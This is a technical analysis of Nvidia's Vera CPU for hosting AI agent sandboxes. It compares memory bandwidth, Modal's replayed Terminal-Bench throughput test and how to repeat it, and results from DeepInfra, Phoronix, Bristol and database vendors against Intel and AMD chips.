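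A small sandbox gains less from the single die. The white paper acknowledges that dividing a chip into domains can work well for clouds that rent out CPUs in small portions, and many agent sandboxes are such portions. A two-core sandbox can fit inside one AMD chiplet, where Nvidia's own tests showed slightly faster communication between cores than on Vera, according to Tom's Hardware. Redpanda, a data company to which Nvidia gave early access, found a similar pattern in its test of communication between cores. Vera was behind when few cores took part and well ahead by 64, ServeTheHome reported. A database or a large build that spreads across most of the chip is more likely to benefit.

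Vera's single shared level 3 cache also lets sandboxes interfere with each other. On an AMD chip, a program that fills the cache mainly affects other programs on the same chiplet, but on Vera it could push out data belonging to any sandbox on the chip. Vera lets software limit each customer's share of the cache and of memory bandwidth, but an operator that wants this protection must set and test those limits.

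### Memory bandwidth per core

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between a chip and its memory each second. Vera connects to LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory, over a link 1,024 bits (128 bytes) wide. At up to 9.6 billion transfers per second, that gives a peak of 1,229 GB/s, which Nvidia rounds to 1.2 TB/s. Dividing 1,229 GB/s by Vera's 88 cores gives about 14 GB/s per core, the figure Nvidia advertises. Dividing the rounded 1.2 TB/s instead gives about 13.6 GB/s.

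The largest Granite Rapids chips have 12 memory channels, according to Intel, and each channel carries 8 bytes per transfer. They run ordinary DDR5 memory at 6.4 billion transfers per second and faster modules, called MRDIMMs, at 8.8 billion. In Nvidia's comparison, each 128-core AMD EPYC 9755, a Turin chip, also had 12 modules of DDR5 at 6.4 billion transfers per second. The table shows the memory bandwidth calculated from these figures.

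| Chip and memory | Peak bandwidth per chip | Cores | Peak bandwidth per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, LPDDR5X | 1,229 GB/s | 88 | 14.0 GB/s |
| Xeon 6980P, MRDIMM | 845 GB/s | 128 | 6.6 GB/s |
| Xeon 6980P, DDR5 | 614 GB/s | 128 | 4.8 GB/s |
| EPYC 9755, DDR5 | 614 GB/s | 128 | 4.8 GB/s |

Vera has 2.9 times the memory bandwidth per core of either x86 chip with DDR5, but only 2.1 times that of the Xeon with MRDIMMs. A buyer comparing it with Granite Rapids therefore needs to know which memory the Intel server uses. The name Granite Rapids also covers smaller chips with up to 86 cores and eight memory channels. Intel's *Memory Bandwidth May Be the Most Overlooked AI Performance Metric* says the company plans to support a second generation of MRDIMMs on its largest Granite Rapids chips in early 2027, at the same top speed.

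Nvidia reports a bigger lead from its own measurements, with 12.7 GB/s of memory bandwidth per core against 3.1 for an x86 rival. Vera reached 91% of its theoretical peak in that test. If the rival was the 128-core EPYC that Nvidia used elsewhere, it reached just under 400 GB/s in total, or 65% of its peak. TechSpot describes the same ceiling in Nvidia's charts. Part of the fourfold lead therefore comes from the rival reaching a smaller share of its peak bandwidth in Nvidia's test, and a buyer could check whether other settings raise that share.

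Few agent tasks need 14 GB/s on every core all the time, because most sandboxes are idle at any moment. Extra bandwidth helps when many sandboxes start heavy tools together, or when agents scan large tables. Nvidia's own results fit this. Its lead was 2.6 times in graph traversal, which depends heavily on memory, and at most 1.8 times in programs closer to agents' work. An operator whose agents mostly compile code should give core speed more weight than bandwidth.

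### What the design gives up

Vera has 88 cores, so each must be about 1.45 times as fast as a core in a 128-core chip for the two chips to match in total throughput. Nvidia advertises up to 1.5 times, so with all cores in use Vera might barely beat the 128-core chip, though each task would finish sooner. Consistent with this, two Veras were about 3% ahead of two EPYC 9755s in Nvidia's own general test of whole-number work. AMD's coming Venice has 256 cores, so each Vera core would have to be 2.9 times as fast as a Venice core for the chips to match. *AMD fires back at Nvidia* (Roach, 2026) reports AMD's claim that Venice beats Vera when each fills a rack.

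Vera also has less level 3 cache than its largest rivals. It has 164 megabytes, or 1.9 megabytes per core, while the Xeon 6980P has 504 megabytes, or 3.9 per core. A program that repeatedly uses a few megabytes of data may have to read from main memory more often on Vera. High bandwidth lets many of these reads happen at once, but each one still takes longer than a read from the cache.

Each chip can have from 256 gigabytes to 1.5 terabytes of memory. In Zheng's range, a sandbox's peak memory use is at most 4 gigabytes. If an operator reserved that much for every sandbox, the smallest configuration would hold at most 64 sandboxes, fewer than the chip has cores, and the largest would hold 384. A buyer should therefore decide how much memory to get before counting cores.

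A technician can replace Vera's memory, which was impossible with Grace's soldered chips. But Vera takes eight modules of a new type, SOCAMM2, so an operator cannot reuse the DDR5 modules from its x86 servers and needs separate spares. Nvidia says customers can buy SOCAMM2 from several makers. Vera also supports expansion memory over CXL, a standard for attaching memory through the server's input and output connections, but data there is further from the cores.

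Nvidia makes only one version of Vera for now, with 88 cores. Intel's Xeon range runs from small chips to ones with 128 large cores or 288 small cores, so an operator whose agents need a lot of memory but little CPU can look for a cheaper Xeon with fewer cores.

### The dispute over Vera's purpose

When Nvidia launched Vera in March 2026, it called the chip the first CPU built for the age of AI agents and reinforcement learning. The phrase "purpose-built for agents" appears again in the July white paper. Arm made a similar claim about its own data-center chip, the AGI CPU.

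Two AMD executives objected in November. Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP and chief Zen architect rebuke claims* reported on separate talks by Mike Clark, who leads the design of AMD's Zen cores, and Madhu Rangarajan, a corporate vice president. Both said that AMD had not foreseen the rise of agents when it began work on Zen 6, the core in Venice. According to the summary in 凤凰网's *AMD高管质疑英伟达、Arm“智能体CPU”* (2026) ("AMD executives question Nvidia's and Arm's 'agent CPUs'"), Rangarajan argued that a chip takes years to develop and that nobody at AMD had planned one for agents four years earlier. Agents also do many kinds of work, from searching data to running code, so AMD thinks they need a range of CPUs instead of a single specialized model.

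AMD has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells such a range and promotes Venice as the best choice for agents. But Nvidia soon conceded the point about timing. On November 18, Roach (2026) reported in *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume it predicted the agentic moment* that, according to Nvidia's CPU chief, the company had not predicted agents and had relied on "base principles, product intuition" and general laws of computer science. Nvidia still expects memory bandwidth to be critical for future agents.

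That answer fits the hardware, though it is hard to reconcile with "purpose-built". Nvidia already needed a CPU that could quickly finish the sequential work its GPUs handle badly. Branch prediction, large caches and fast memory also help databases and compilers as well as agents, so a chip can suit agents even if nobody designed it for them. Buyers should therefore give little weight to either Nvidia's marketing or AMD's objection, because neither shows how fast Vera runs a particular agent's tools.

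## Testing a CPU with many sandboxes at once

Modal built the Agentless Agent Bench to measure how fast Vera runs agents' tools on a crowded host. The test replays 50 ready-made solutions to command-line tasks instead of running agents. It runs more and more of them at once and counts how many the machine finishes correctly in a fixed time. An operator with access to two servers can repeat most of this and substitute its own tasks for Modal's.

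### Terminal-Bench and its ready-made solutions

Modal took the solutions from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks that people wrote and checked by hand, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). An agent may have to compile a program, configure a system, train a model or debug a broken environment. Each task has four parts:

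- an instruction in plain language
- a container with the necessary files and programs, built with the widely used tool Docker
- a verifier, which is a set of tests that check the result
- an oracle solution, which is a script that completes the task in one correct way

If the shop's refund repair were a Terminal-Bench task, the oracle solution would make the correct edit and recompile the program, and the verifier would check the refunds. People normally run oracle solutions to confirm that the tasks and their own installation are working. Oracle solutions suit a CPU test because they don't use a model, so both machines run the same commands.

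With a live agent, much of the result would depend on the model. The agent might take different steps each time, as one did when Zheng's team ran one task three times, or it might fail. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks. In a CPU test, the other 15 attempts would have used processor time without adding to the count, for reasons unrelated to the processor.

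The service that runs the model can distort the result further. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that one model scored zero when its shared service was overloaded and 0.347 on a rerun. In a CPU test with live agents, the agents send more requests to the model service as the number of sandboxes grows. If the service reaches its limit before the CPUs do, the faster CPU will look no better than the slower one.

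### How to repeat the test

The steps below follow the accounts of Modal's test by EconoTimes and Killian, with suggestions for the details that a buyer has to settle.

1. Choose the tasks. Modal's 50 include compiling code, searching files, emulating hardware devices, and working with Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code.
2. Remove the network calls, as Modal did, so that a slow website cannot affect the result. Any package that a solution would download has to be in the container image already.
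3. Build each image for both x86 and Arm, and give the containers the same CPU and memory limits on both machines.
4. Check every task. Harbor, the official program for running Terminal-Bench 2.0, runs all the oracle solutions with the command `harbor run -d terminal-bench/terminal-bench-2 -a oracle`. It copies each solution into its container and executes it, and a test script then checks the result. Drop any task that fails on either machine.
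5. Start the containers before starting the clock. Modal calls its containers "prewarmed", and this step keeps their start-up time out of the result.
6. Run each task alone several times and record how long it takes.
7. Run a fixed number of tasks at once, for example ten, and start another whenever one finishes. At the end of the period, count the tasks that passed their verifiers.
8. Repeat step 7 with 25, 50, 100 and 200 tasks at once, and continue until the count stops rising.

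Counting only verified tasks matters because a crash can end a task early. Otherwise, a machine that ran out of memory and killed half its compilers would appear to finish very quickly.

The fixed period should be many times longer than the longest task. If the period is ten minutes and all the tasks start together, a machine that takes 4.9 minutes per task completes two in each container. A machine that takes 5.1 minutes completes only one, with another nearly done. A 4% difference in speed then looks like a twofold difference in throughput. Staggering the starts also reduces this error.

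The order of tasks can also skew the results. If one container repeats a five-second file search and another repeats a five-minute compile, they complete 120 searches and two compiles in ten minutes. A chip that searched twice as fast but compiled no faster would nearly double the total number of completed tasks. Drawing tasks from a shuffled list of all 50 gives each task about the same number of runs.

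The program that starts the tasks and collects the results should run on a separate machine, which must not become the bottleneck. *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far* (Snelling, 2026) describes trying to create about 10,000 sandboxes from one virtual machine with a single network connection. The measurements soon reflected the limits of that machine instead of the services under test.

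### Modal's results

With many tasks running together, Vera completed up to twice as many as an equivalent Intel Granite Rapids system. Individual tasks took about as long on Vera as on the Intel system, and sometimes less. When Modal ran the tasks one at a time, Vera's advantage was smaller, and EconoTimes calls it inconsistent.

The solo results only modestly support Nvidia's main argument for the chip, its single-core speed. If that speed were Vera's main strength, it should have shown most clearly in the solo runs. Modal's results fit better with Nvidia's other claim, that Vera's cores keep their speed when the whole chip is busy.

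Part of the change under load may come from the Intel chip slowing down. If Modal used the 128-core Xeon 6980P, its lower top clock speed when all cores are boosted would by itself make processor-bound tasks take about 1.2 times as long, well short of a factor of two. Memory bandwidth, threads that share a core, and data in a distant part of the memory could account for the rest. These causes can't be separated by counting finished tasks, but a buyer can record clock speeds and memory traffic during the test to see which changes as the load rises.

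Gains varied between tasks when each ran alone, so the average over 50 tasks may be a poor guide to how much a particular agent would gain. An operator whose agents mainly compile code should look at the results for the compile tasks, both alone and under load.

### What "up to twice" can hide

Two imaginary servers, A and B, run tasks that take 60 seconds each on an empty machine. The figures in this table are invented.

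| Tasks running at once | A: tasks per minute | A: average time | B: tasks per minute | B: average time | B's throughput relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60 s | 10 | 60 s | 1.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 60 s | 25 | 60 s | 1.0 |
| 50 | 46 | 65 s | 50 | 60 s | 1.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 120 s | 90 | 67 s | 1.8 |
| 200 | 50 | 240 s | 100 | 120 s | 2.0 |

An operator who never runs more than 25 tasks at once would gain nothing from choosing B over A. At 50 tasks, B's throughput is about 9% higher. It is double A's only at 200 tasks, where customers wait two minutes on B and four on A for a job that should take one. B's maker could truthfully advertise "up to twice the throughput" based on the 200-task result.

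On a graph, each server's throughput would first rise in a straight line, because every extra task gets a free core. It would then flatten as the server ran out of capacity, at about 50 tasks for A and somewhat above 100 for B. Beyond that point, more tasks only lengthen the wait, and throughput may fall if the machine runs short of memory. If A dropped to 25 tasks a minute at 200 tasks, B's lead would grow to a factor of four, but no sensible operator would put that load on A. The largest ratio on the graph may therefore be mostly due to overloading the weaker machine.

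Modal's replayed tasks never pause to wait for a model, so an operator placing its own hosts on such a graph needs to count active sandboxes, not sandboxes sold. At the waiting times *Sandman* reports (74–91%), a host with 300 sandboxes would have 27 to 78 active on average. In the table, B has almost no lead at the lower end of that range and a substantial one at the upper end. Vera's speed advantage can therefore differ between two operators who sell the same number of sandboxes.

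### Throughput and waiting time together

Throughput and task time are linked by a simple formula, known as Little's law. If a machine always has *N* tasks running and each takes *T* minutes on average, it completes

*X* = *N* / *T*

tasks per minute. In the table, 100 tasks at 120 seconds (two minutes) each give A 50 tasks a minute.

*Metal Sandbox* (2026) applies the same formula to coding agents on Apple M4 computers. Four agent sessions shared each computer and took 45.1 minutes on average, including 21.0 minutes waiting for tools to start. Without that wait, a session would have taken about 24.1 minutes. Comparing 4/45.1 with 1/24.1 gives an estimated 2.14 times the throughput of running one session at a time. The computer's owner benefits from the higher throughput, but each user waits nearly twice as long, which a throughput figure alone would not show.

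By the formula, if both machines had the same number of tasks running and Vera finished twice as many per minute, its average task time must have been half the other machine's. But Modal reports task times that were similar or only sometimes shorter. Vera may have been running more tasks at once when Modal compared the two. In the table, A with 50 tasks and B with 100 have nearly the same task time, 65 and 67 seconds, and B completes almost twice as many tasks. Running more tasks at once would also fit Modal's hope, as EconoTimes reports it, of placing more jobs on each host without making them slower.

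Tasks on the Intel machine may instead have failed their verifiers under load, which would lower its count without lengthening the times of the successful tasks. Modal may also have divided the throughput by the number of cores. The first explanation would be the best for a buyer, because customers would notice no difference while the host did twice the work. Buyers could ask Modal how many tasks each machine was running when it measured the twofold gain.

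A buyer can avoid this uncertainty by setting a limit on waiting time, then finding the highest throughput within it. DeepInfra did this in its load test, where 99% of responses had to arrive within six seconds and no request could fail. For A and B, a limit of 70 seconds would give an almost twofold lead. A limit of 62 seconds would put A somewhat below 50 tasks at once and B somewhat above, and the lead would be much smaller. The slowest few percent of tasks need their own limit, since an average can hide them.

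### Which machines Modal compared

Modal's published benchmark compares Vera only with Intel's Granite Rapids, although some press reports also include AMD. Tom's Hardware, drawing on Reuters, attributes the AMD comparison to "preliminary evaluations", so Modal may also have run tests it did not publish. Vera's lead over AMD may be smaller than its lead over Intel. In general tests by Phoronix, Vera beat the Xeon 6980P by 55% and AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F by only 10%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*.

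On November 5, Coutand restated the result for Nvidia, writing that Modal had achieved up to twice the sandbox throughput "per core" of comparable x86 hardware, with gains that grow under heavy load. EconoTimes and Killian compare whole systems instead. The two versions agree only if the machines had the same number of cores, and Granite Rapids chips are sold with many different core counts. The table shows how much the choice of measure could matter if each machine had one chip and used all its cores.

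| Cores in the Intel chip | If Vera's chip did twice the work, its gain per core | If each Vera core did twice the work, the gain per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 86 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 128 | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |

Both versions would be true with an 86-core chip, but they would describe very different results with the 128-core Xeon. A chip that does 1.4 times the work saves an operator far fewer servers than one that does twice the work.

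The per-core version of the claim is safer for planning when the alternative is a 128-core Xeon. Nvidia would have had good reason to advertise a twofold gain per chip over Intel's largest model, but it chose the narrower wording. A buyer should ask Modal for the exact Intel model and its memory type, how many chips each server has, and whether "core" means a whole core or a single thread.

### Adding live agents

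Modal's test runs oracle solutions, not complete sessions by live agents. Oracle solutions are a poor imitation of those sessions because they leave out the agent's exploration, mistakes and repeated test runs. The sixteen agent sessions in *Metal Sandbox* contained 1,279 tool commands, or about 80 each. Many such commands are short, so starting processes and reading small files may take a larger share of the CPU's time in live sessions than in Modal's test.

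Replayed solutions also load the machine more steadily than agents do. Zheng and colleagues found peaks of up to 15.4 times an agent's average resource use. Tool calls could raise memory use from a baseline of about 185 megabytes to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes before it fell back. A test without pauses may overstate how much a faster chip helps during quiet periods, but it can also miss the moments when many agents start heavy tools together.

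A buyer can add this behavior without paying for a model in every run by replaying recorded sessions. *Before They Can Solve* describes a recording program that sits between the agent and the model and stores every request and reply. The program worked with four families of agents. During replay, a command that differs from the recorded one causes an error instead of running, so the researchers notice when a session no longer matches the recording. For a CPU test, the replay should keep the original arrival times and the pauses for the model's replies.

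The choice of tasks is another weakness. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench often differ from developers' real work. The paper is about measuring agents' skill, but the objection also applies to CPU tests, because an unusual mix of tasks loads the CPU in an unusual way. A buyer could avoid this problem by testing with a few hundred recorded sessions from its own agents.

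### Adding the network and start-up

Removing network calls makes the test repeatable, but it also removes part of software installation, the work that causes the tenfold jumps in CPU use that Modal reports. Installation usually begins with a download, which the CPU then has to decrypt and unpack. A buyer can restore this work by keeping copies of the packages on a server in the same building and having the sandboxes download from there. Each run will then fetch the same files at about the same speed.

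Tests with prewarmed containers don't measure start-up time. Weld and Adams report in *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds* that when Modal's new scheduler sent many containers to one machine at once, they all needed the same Linux kernel lock to set up their network connections, and only one could hold it at a time. Some took tens of seconds to start, so Modal changed its network setup. In a later test, the median start took less than half a second, but the slowest starts still took longer than the engineers wanted, partly because of that lock.

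A faster core may release the lock sooner, but more cores would only lengthen the queue for it. The buyer should therefore measure start-up in a separate run, starting 1, 10 and 100 sandboxes at once, and record the slowest start times as well as the median.

### Adding production isolation

Modal isolates its customers' code with gVisor, according to its *Best Code Execution Sandbox for Sourcegraph Amp* (2026). The benchmark ran in Docker containers, which do not use gVisor by default, so it probably leaves out gVisor's overhead. That overhead may differ between Vera and an Intel chip, so the twofold gain could be smaller or larger in production.

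Docker can also run containers under gVisor, so a buyer can repeat the test with only that setting changed. MicroVMs can add another bottleneck. In DeepInfra's test of a full Vera chip, the process of starting microVMs reached its limit before the CPU did. In such a case, a faster chip would not let the operator run more sandboxes without better start-up software.

### Adding power and price

A buyer can connect a meter to each server and record its power at every step of the test, including when the server is idle. Dividing the energy used by the number of verified tasks gives the energy per task. The record should include Vera's power setting and the power drawn by memory and fans.

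Limiting power can reverse the ranking of two CPUs. AMD estimated that in racks limited to 100 kilowatts, the Xeon 6980P would do about 46% more work than Vera. AMD sells a rival to both chips and based its estimate on a model of six workloads, so the estimate does not refute Modal's measurement, but it does show why a buyer with a fixed power supply needs to consider power use as well as throughput.

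To compare prices, a buyer can divide each server's hourly cost by the number of verified tasks it completes in an hour, at a load where customers' waiting times are still acceptable. Suppose A costs $6 an hour and completes 46 tasks a minute, while B costs $10 an hour and completes 90. A thousand tasks then cost $2.17 on A and $1.85 on B. B does almost twice the work but saves only about 15% per task, and the buyer has to weigh that saving against the cost of moving its software to Arm.

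## Checking Modal's result against other tests

Other tests make Modal's twofold gain over Intel believable per core but less so for a whole chip, and they show a smaller lead over AMD. The most useful tests come from companies that run agents themselves. General benchmarks resemble agents' work less, but the people who ran them usually named the exact rival chip, which several of the agent companies did not.

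### DeepInfra's test of a production agent

The most detailed account of an agent test is DeepInfra's *We Benchmarked NVIDIA Vera, the CPU for Agents. Here's What We Measured* (2026). The company recorded traffic from one of its production agents and replayed it at a fixed pace. Each turn included fixed amounts of three kinds of CPU work: running the branching logic that coordinates an agent (orchestration), starting sandboxed code, and moving large amounts of data through memory.

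Each chip could use 20 cores, with one thread per core, and DeepInfra discarded any run that used more. The table gives each chip's time for one orchestration step. Vera's lead is the other chip's time divided by Vera's.

| Chip | Plain containers | Vera's lead | MicroVMs | Vera's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 29 ms | – | 58 ms | – |
| AMD Turin | 35 ms | 1.2 times | 87 ms | 1.5 times |
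| Intel Granite Rapids | 51 ms | 1.8 times | 103 ms | 1.8 times |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 64 ms | 2.2 times | 122 ms | 2.1 times |

Nvidia later misreported this result. On November 5, Coutand wrote on the company's blog that Vera had reached up to 2.2 times the speed of the "best" x86 processor in DeepInfra's test. That figure comes from the comparison with Sapphire Rapids, an older Intel generation and the slowest of the four chips. The best x86 chip was Turin, and DeepInfra found that each step took 17% less time on Vera than on Turin in plain containers. At 2.2 times the speed, each step would have taken less than half as long.

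DeepInfra's headline claim that Vera beat Nvidia's advertised gain of 1.8 times by a wide margin also depends on the comparison with the older chip, Sapphire Rapids. Before Vera arrived, DeepInfra had decided to judge Nvidia's figure by orchestration time per core in plain containers, a sensible precaution against picking a flattering measure afterwards. On that measure, Vera's gain exceeds 1.8 times only against Sapphire Rapids. Its lead over Granite Rapids, 1.76 times before rounding, falls just short.

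Vera's lead over Turin is larger in microVMs because isolation slowed Turin more. A step in a microVM took 2.5 times as long as in a plain container on Turin, and twice as long on Vera. The right-hand columns therefore apply to operators that run untrusted code in microVMs.

Vera was faster in this test mostly because its core completed more instructions per cycle, 3.62 against 2.44 on both Intel chips. Cache misses stayed below 1%, so memory bandwidth can't have contributed much. Vera was 1.76 times as fast as Granite Rapids. The higher instruction rate accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the rest must come from clock speed or from needing fewer instructions.

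The number of agents that fit on 20 cores is more useful to an operator than the time for one step. Within the six-second limit, Vera ran 256 agents in microVMs. The x86 chips ran 160, although Granite Rapids reached 192 on its best day. Vera's capacity was therefore 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the x86 chips, below Modal's twofold figure.

The 20-core test used less than a quarter of Vera's cores, and with the others idle, the agents could have had the shared cache and memory bandwidth to themselves. DeepInfra partly tested for this by running a language model on 56 of the remaining cores, which reduced the agents' performance by less than 3%. It also ran at least 574 agents on a whole chip before microVM start-up stopped the test. That is 6.5 agents per core, about half the density of the 20-core test, so it isn't safe to assume that a full Vera can hold 1,100 agents.

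DeepInfra also tested one of its own Granite Rapids servers, whose clock it had capped at about 2.55 gigahertz to keep speeds steady when serving models. That server ran agents more slowly than the cloud version of the same chip. If a buyer compares Vera with servers already in use, part of the difference may come from how those servers are set up.

DeepInfra's and Modal's results differ on when Vera's advantage appears. DeepInfra found a large lead over Granite Rapids in a single step and a smaller one in capacity. Modal found a small, inconsistent lead when tasks ran alone and its largest lead under load. The workloads may explain the difference, because DeepInfra's orchestration step is almost pure processor work, while Modal's tasks also involve files and many short processes. Modal also appears to have loaded the whole machine, where more tasks compete for memory.

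### Perplexity, Prime Intellect and Daytona

Perplexity's test resembles Modal's tasks more closely. Perplexity cloned a code repository and ran the project's tests in sandboxes, according to DataCenterNews US. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that such work ran about 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on Perplexity's "current production references", and that Vera launched concurrent sandboxes 1.9 times as fast. NVIDIA gives the launch figure as "up to" 1.9. Perplexity's vice president Nate Kupp compares Vera with "traditional CPUs" in The Star's *Perplexity says it plans to use Nvidia's new CPU* (2026).

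None of these accounts names the rival chip. If Perplexity's production machines are a few years old, the gain over a new Xeon would be smaller, as DeepInfra's two Intel results illustrate. The launch figure also matters less because Perplexity's sandbox system reconnects to existing sandboxes much more often than it launches new ones. In one week, it created more than 1.25 million sandboxes and made 11.9 million reconnections.

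Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training AI models, measured how many reinforcement learning tasks sandboxes complete. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* reports an average gain of 30% per CPU over x86 chips, which are again unnamed. If "CPU" means a whole chip and the rival had 128 cores, each Vera core did 1.9 times as much work, very close to Modal's result as Nvidia restated it per core. If the rival had 64 cores, each Vera core did slightly less than each x86 core. Nvidia also says Prime Intellect saw memory latency stay low as more workloads ran in parallel, which would help explain a gain that grows with load.

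Daytona, which sells sandboxes for agents, reported the largest gap. It brought 1,000 sandboxes online in 10.8 seconds on Vera, Coutand writes, compared with 88.4 seconds on x86, apparently for the same job. The launch was 8.2 times as fast on Vera. No other test suggests that Vera's cores are eight times as fast as a rival's, so something else probably slowed the x86 machine. The kernel lock that delayed Modal's containers shows how this can happen. An operator with slow launches should look for such a bottleneck before buying new chips, because a software change may remove it.

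Daytona also completed 12.7 jobs per second with 2,000 sandboxes on Vera. If every sandbox always had a job, the average job took 157 seconds, by Little's law. This is evidence that Vera can run a very large number of sandboxes at once, but not that it does so better than a Xeon, because Coutand gives no x86 figure for this part of the test.

### Phoronix's tests at Nvidia's headquarters

Phoronix, the site that reported the Linux scheduler fault, published the first public benchmarks of Vera in May 2026. Its founder, Michael Larabel, tested one chip on compiling, Python, Java, file compression, video encoding and databases. As mentioned earlier, Vera led AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F, which runs at up to 5 gigahertz, by an average of about 10%, and Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P by 55%.

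A few very large wins raised those averages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* cites the ClickHouse database, a Java suite and a test in the Lua language, and says Vera did not win most tests outright. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike* says Vera and AMD's chips each won some video encoding tests. In the compression program 7-Zip, Vera was nearly 20% faster per core than any x86 chip.

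Of the tests in the set, compiling is the closest to what coding agents do. Vera built the Linux kernel in 20 seconds, the fastest result in the test, and was twice as fast per core as a 128-core processor, according to NVIDIA. But when Larabel compiled gem5, a program that simulates computer hardware, AMD's EPYC 9575F beat Vera per core.

Larabel had one day with a pre-production machine at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara. *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose* (Cozma and Lam, 2026) reports that Nvidia chose which kinds of work Phoronix could test and did not allow it to monitor power or clock speed. Nvidia could therefore leave out unfavorable work, but it had not written the tests, which Larabel already ran on other servers. Cozma and Lam criticize much of Nvidia's white paper but accept these results as evidence of a fast core.

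In October, Phoronix tested a server with two Vera CPUs on scientific programs, including airflow simulation and weather forecasting. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) ("NVIDIA Vera shows superiority over AMD and Intel chips in HPC benchmarks") lists the competing systems as pairs of the EPYC 9575F, the 128-core EPYC 9755 and the Xeon 6980P. Vera did best on programs that depended heavily on memory, according to TweakPC's *NVIDIA*. Few agents run scientific programs like these, so the results deserve little weight in a decision about sandboxes.

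### Tom's Hardware's test of standalone Vera

The broadest general test is Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center*, which Jake Roach published on October 30. It compares standalone Vera with AMD's Turin and with Granite Rapids-AP, the version of Granite Rapids with the most cores and memory channels. The tests fall into six groups:

- SPEC CPU, an industry-standard set of processor tests
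- Python and AI
- memory and compression
- Java, databases and encryption
- scientific computing and compilation
- encoding and rendering

This range makes the test a useful check on Phoronix's first one, which was limited to permitted workloads and could have hidden weaknesses elsewhere. Vera ranked first in Python, and Roach describes its memory bandwidth as unmatched. The Python result is more relevant to most agents, because many agent frameworks and tools use Python, and its branching code suits Olympus. DeepInfra's orchestration result is consistent with this.

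The bandwidth result came from a local server, which Roach compared with one containing two Xeon 6 chips. Two Xeon 6980Ps with ordinary DDR5 have the same specified peak bandwidth as one Vera, 1,229 GB/s. A large lead for Vera therefore implies that its server also had two chips, or that Vera came much closer to its peak than the Xeons did.

Roach finds that Nvidia's performance claims have substance. No standard benchmark measures CPUs on an agent's work from start to finish, so Tom's Hardware had to use separate programs to judge how well Vera suits agents. A lead in Python makes faster tool calls likely, but it is weaker evidence for Modal's result, which depends on how a host behaves when many sandboxes are busy.

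### A comparison from the University of Bristol

*NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026), from the University of Bristol, best explains why Vera wins some tests and loses others. It compared one Vera chip with a 96-core Turin and a 96-core Granite Rapids, using the same compiler for all of them. Vera won most tests. Across six scientific programs, it led Granite Rapids by about 10% on average, calculated from each chip's gain over Grace.

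Vera was much slower than its competitors in some tests. Granite Rapids ran the molecular simulation program GROMACS 1.65 times as fast as Vera, and Turin ran a test of how drug molecules bind 2.38 times as fast. Both programs apply the same arithmetic to many numbers. Turin's vector instructions handle 512 bits at once, while Vera's handle 128, so Vera needed far more instructions. An agent that runs simulations on the CPU could therefore be slower on Vera.

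Vera's memory bandwidth was its clearest strength. With all cores active, it moved 1,088 GB/s, against 553 GB/s on Granite Rapids and 332 GB/s on Turin. Twelve active cores used about 98% of the bandwidth that all 96 reached on Turin, but about two thirds of the all-core bandwidth on Vera. Many sandboxes running memory-heavy tools at once would therefore run short of bandwidth much sooner on that Turin machine. But for data too large for the caches, Vera had the longest memory latency of the chips tested.

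Moore and colleagues also clarify how the two threads on each Vera core share its resources. When one thread is idle, the core gives the other nearly everything, then divides the resources again when both are busy. Using both threads raised average performance by 11% on the scientific programs, and DeepInfra gained 20.5% with its agents at high load. An operator who sells all 176 threads can therefore expect perhaps 10% to 20% more work from the chip than from one thread per core, not twice as much. In one Bristol test, though, the two threads competed for cache and performance fell by 39%.

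### Databases and data streams

Agents often query databases, and several database companies have tested their own products on Vera. ClickHouse ran its standard program without tuning it for the chip. Coutand reports that the program's speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cores, up to 176, and that Vera came first in the hardware ranking of ClickBench, ClickHouse's own benchmark. Each Vera chip has 88 cores, so ClickHouse used two chips, unless Coutand is counting threads.

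DuckLabs, the company behind the DuckDB database, measured Vera at about 1.5 times the median performance of an Intel Xeon 6. The test ran TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, on about a terabyte of data. "Xeon 6" covers many models, so the result doesn't show whether Vera would beat Intel's largest chip by as much.

Redpanda (2026), which makes software for streaming data between programs, published much fuller results. It sent 200,000 messages a second through each system and recorded the time within which 99% of operations finished.

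| Setup | Vera | Granite Rapids | Turin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the program on 8 cores | 7.9 ms | 9.2 ms | 10.2 ms |
| One copy on 32 cores | 3.9 ms | 7.0 ms | 13.0 ms |
| Three linked copies on 8 cores each | 3.3 ms | 9.0 ms | 18.6 ms |

Vera's lead over Turin grew from 1.3 times to 5.6 times. The load was the same throughout, so the 5.6 figure means Vera had shorter delays, not that it handled 5.6 times as many messages. NVIDIA later advertised up to six times lower latency than leading x86 chips, but in Redpanda's table only Genoa, AMD's previous generation, trailed Vera by that much.

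Redpanda also measured how quickly cores could pass data to one another. Turin was 36% ahead of Vera with eight cores, but with 64 cores Vera was 73% ahead of Turin and 54% ahead of Granite Rapids. Bristol's measurements help explain the reversal. Communication within one of Turin's eight-core chiplets took about 27 nanoseconds, but between chiplets it took 130 to 244. On Vera, the most it took was 77 nanoseconds.

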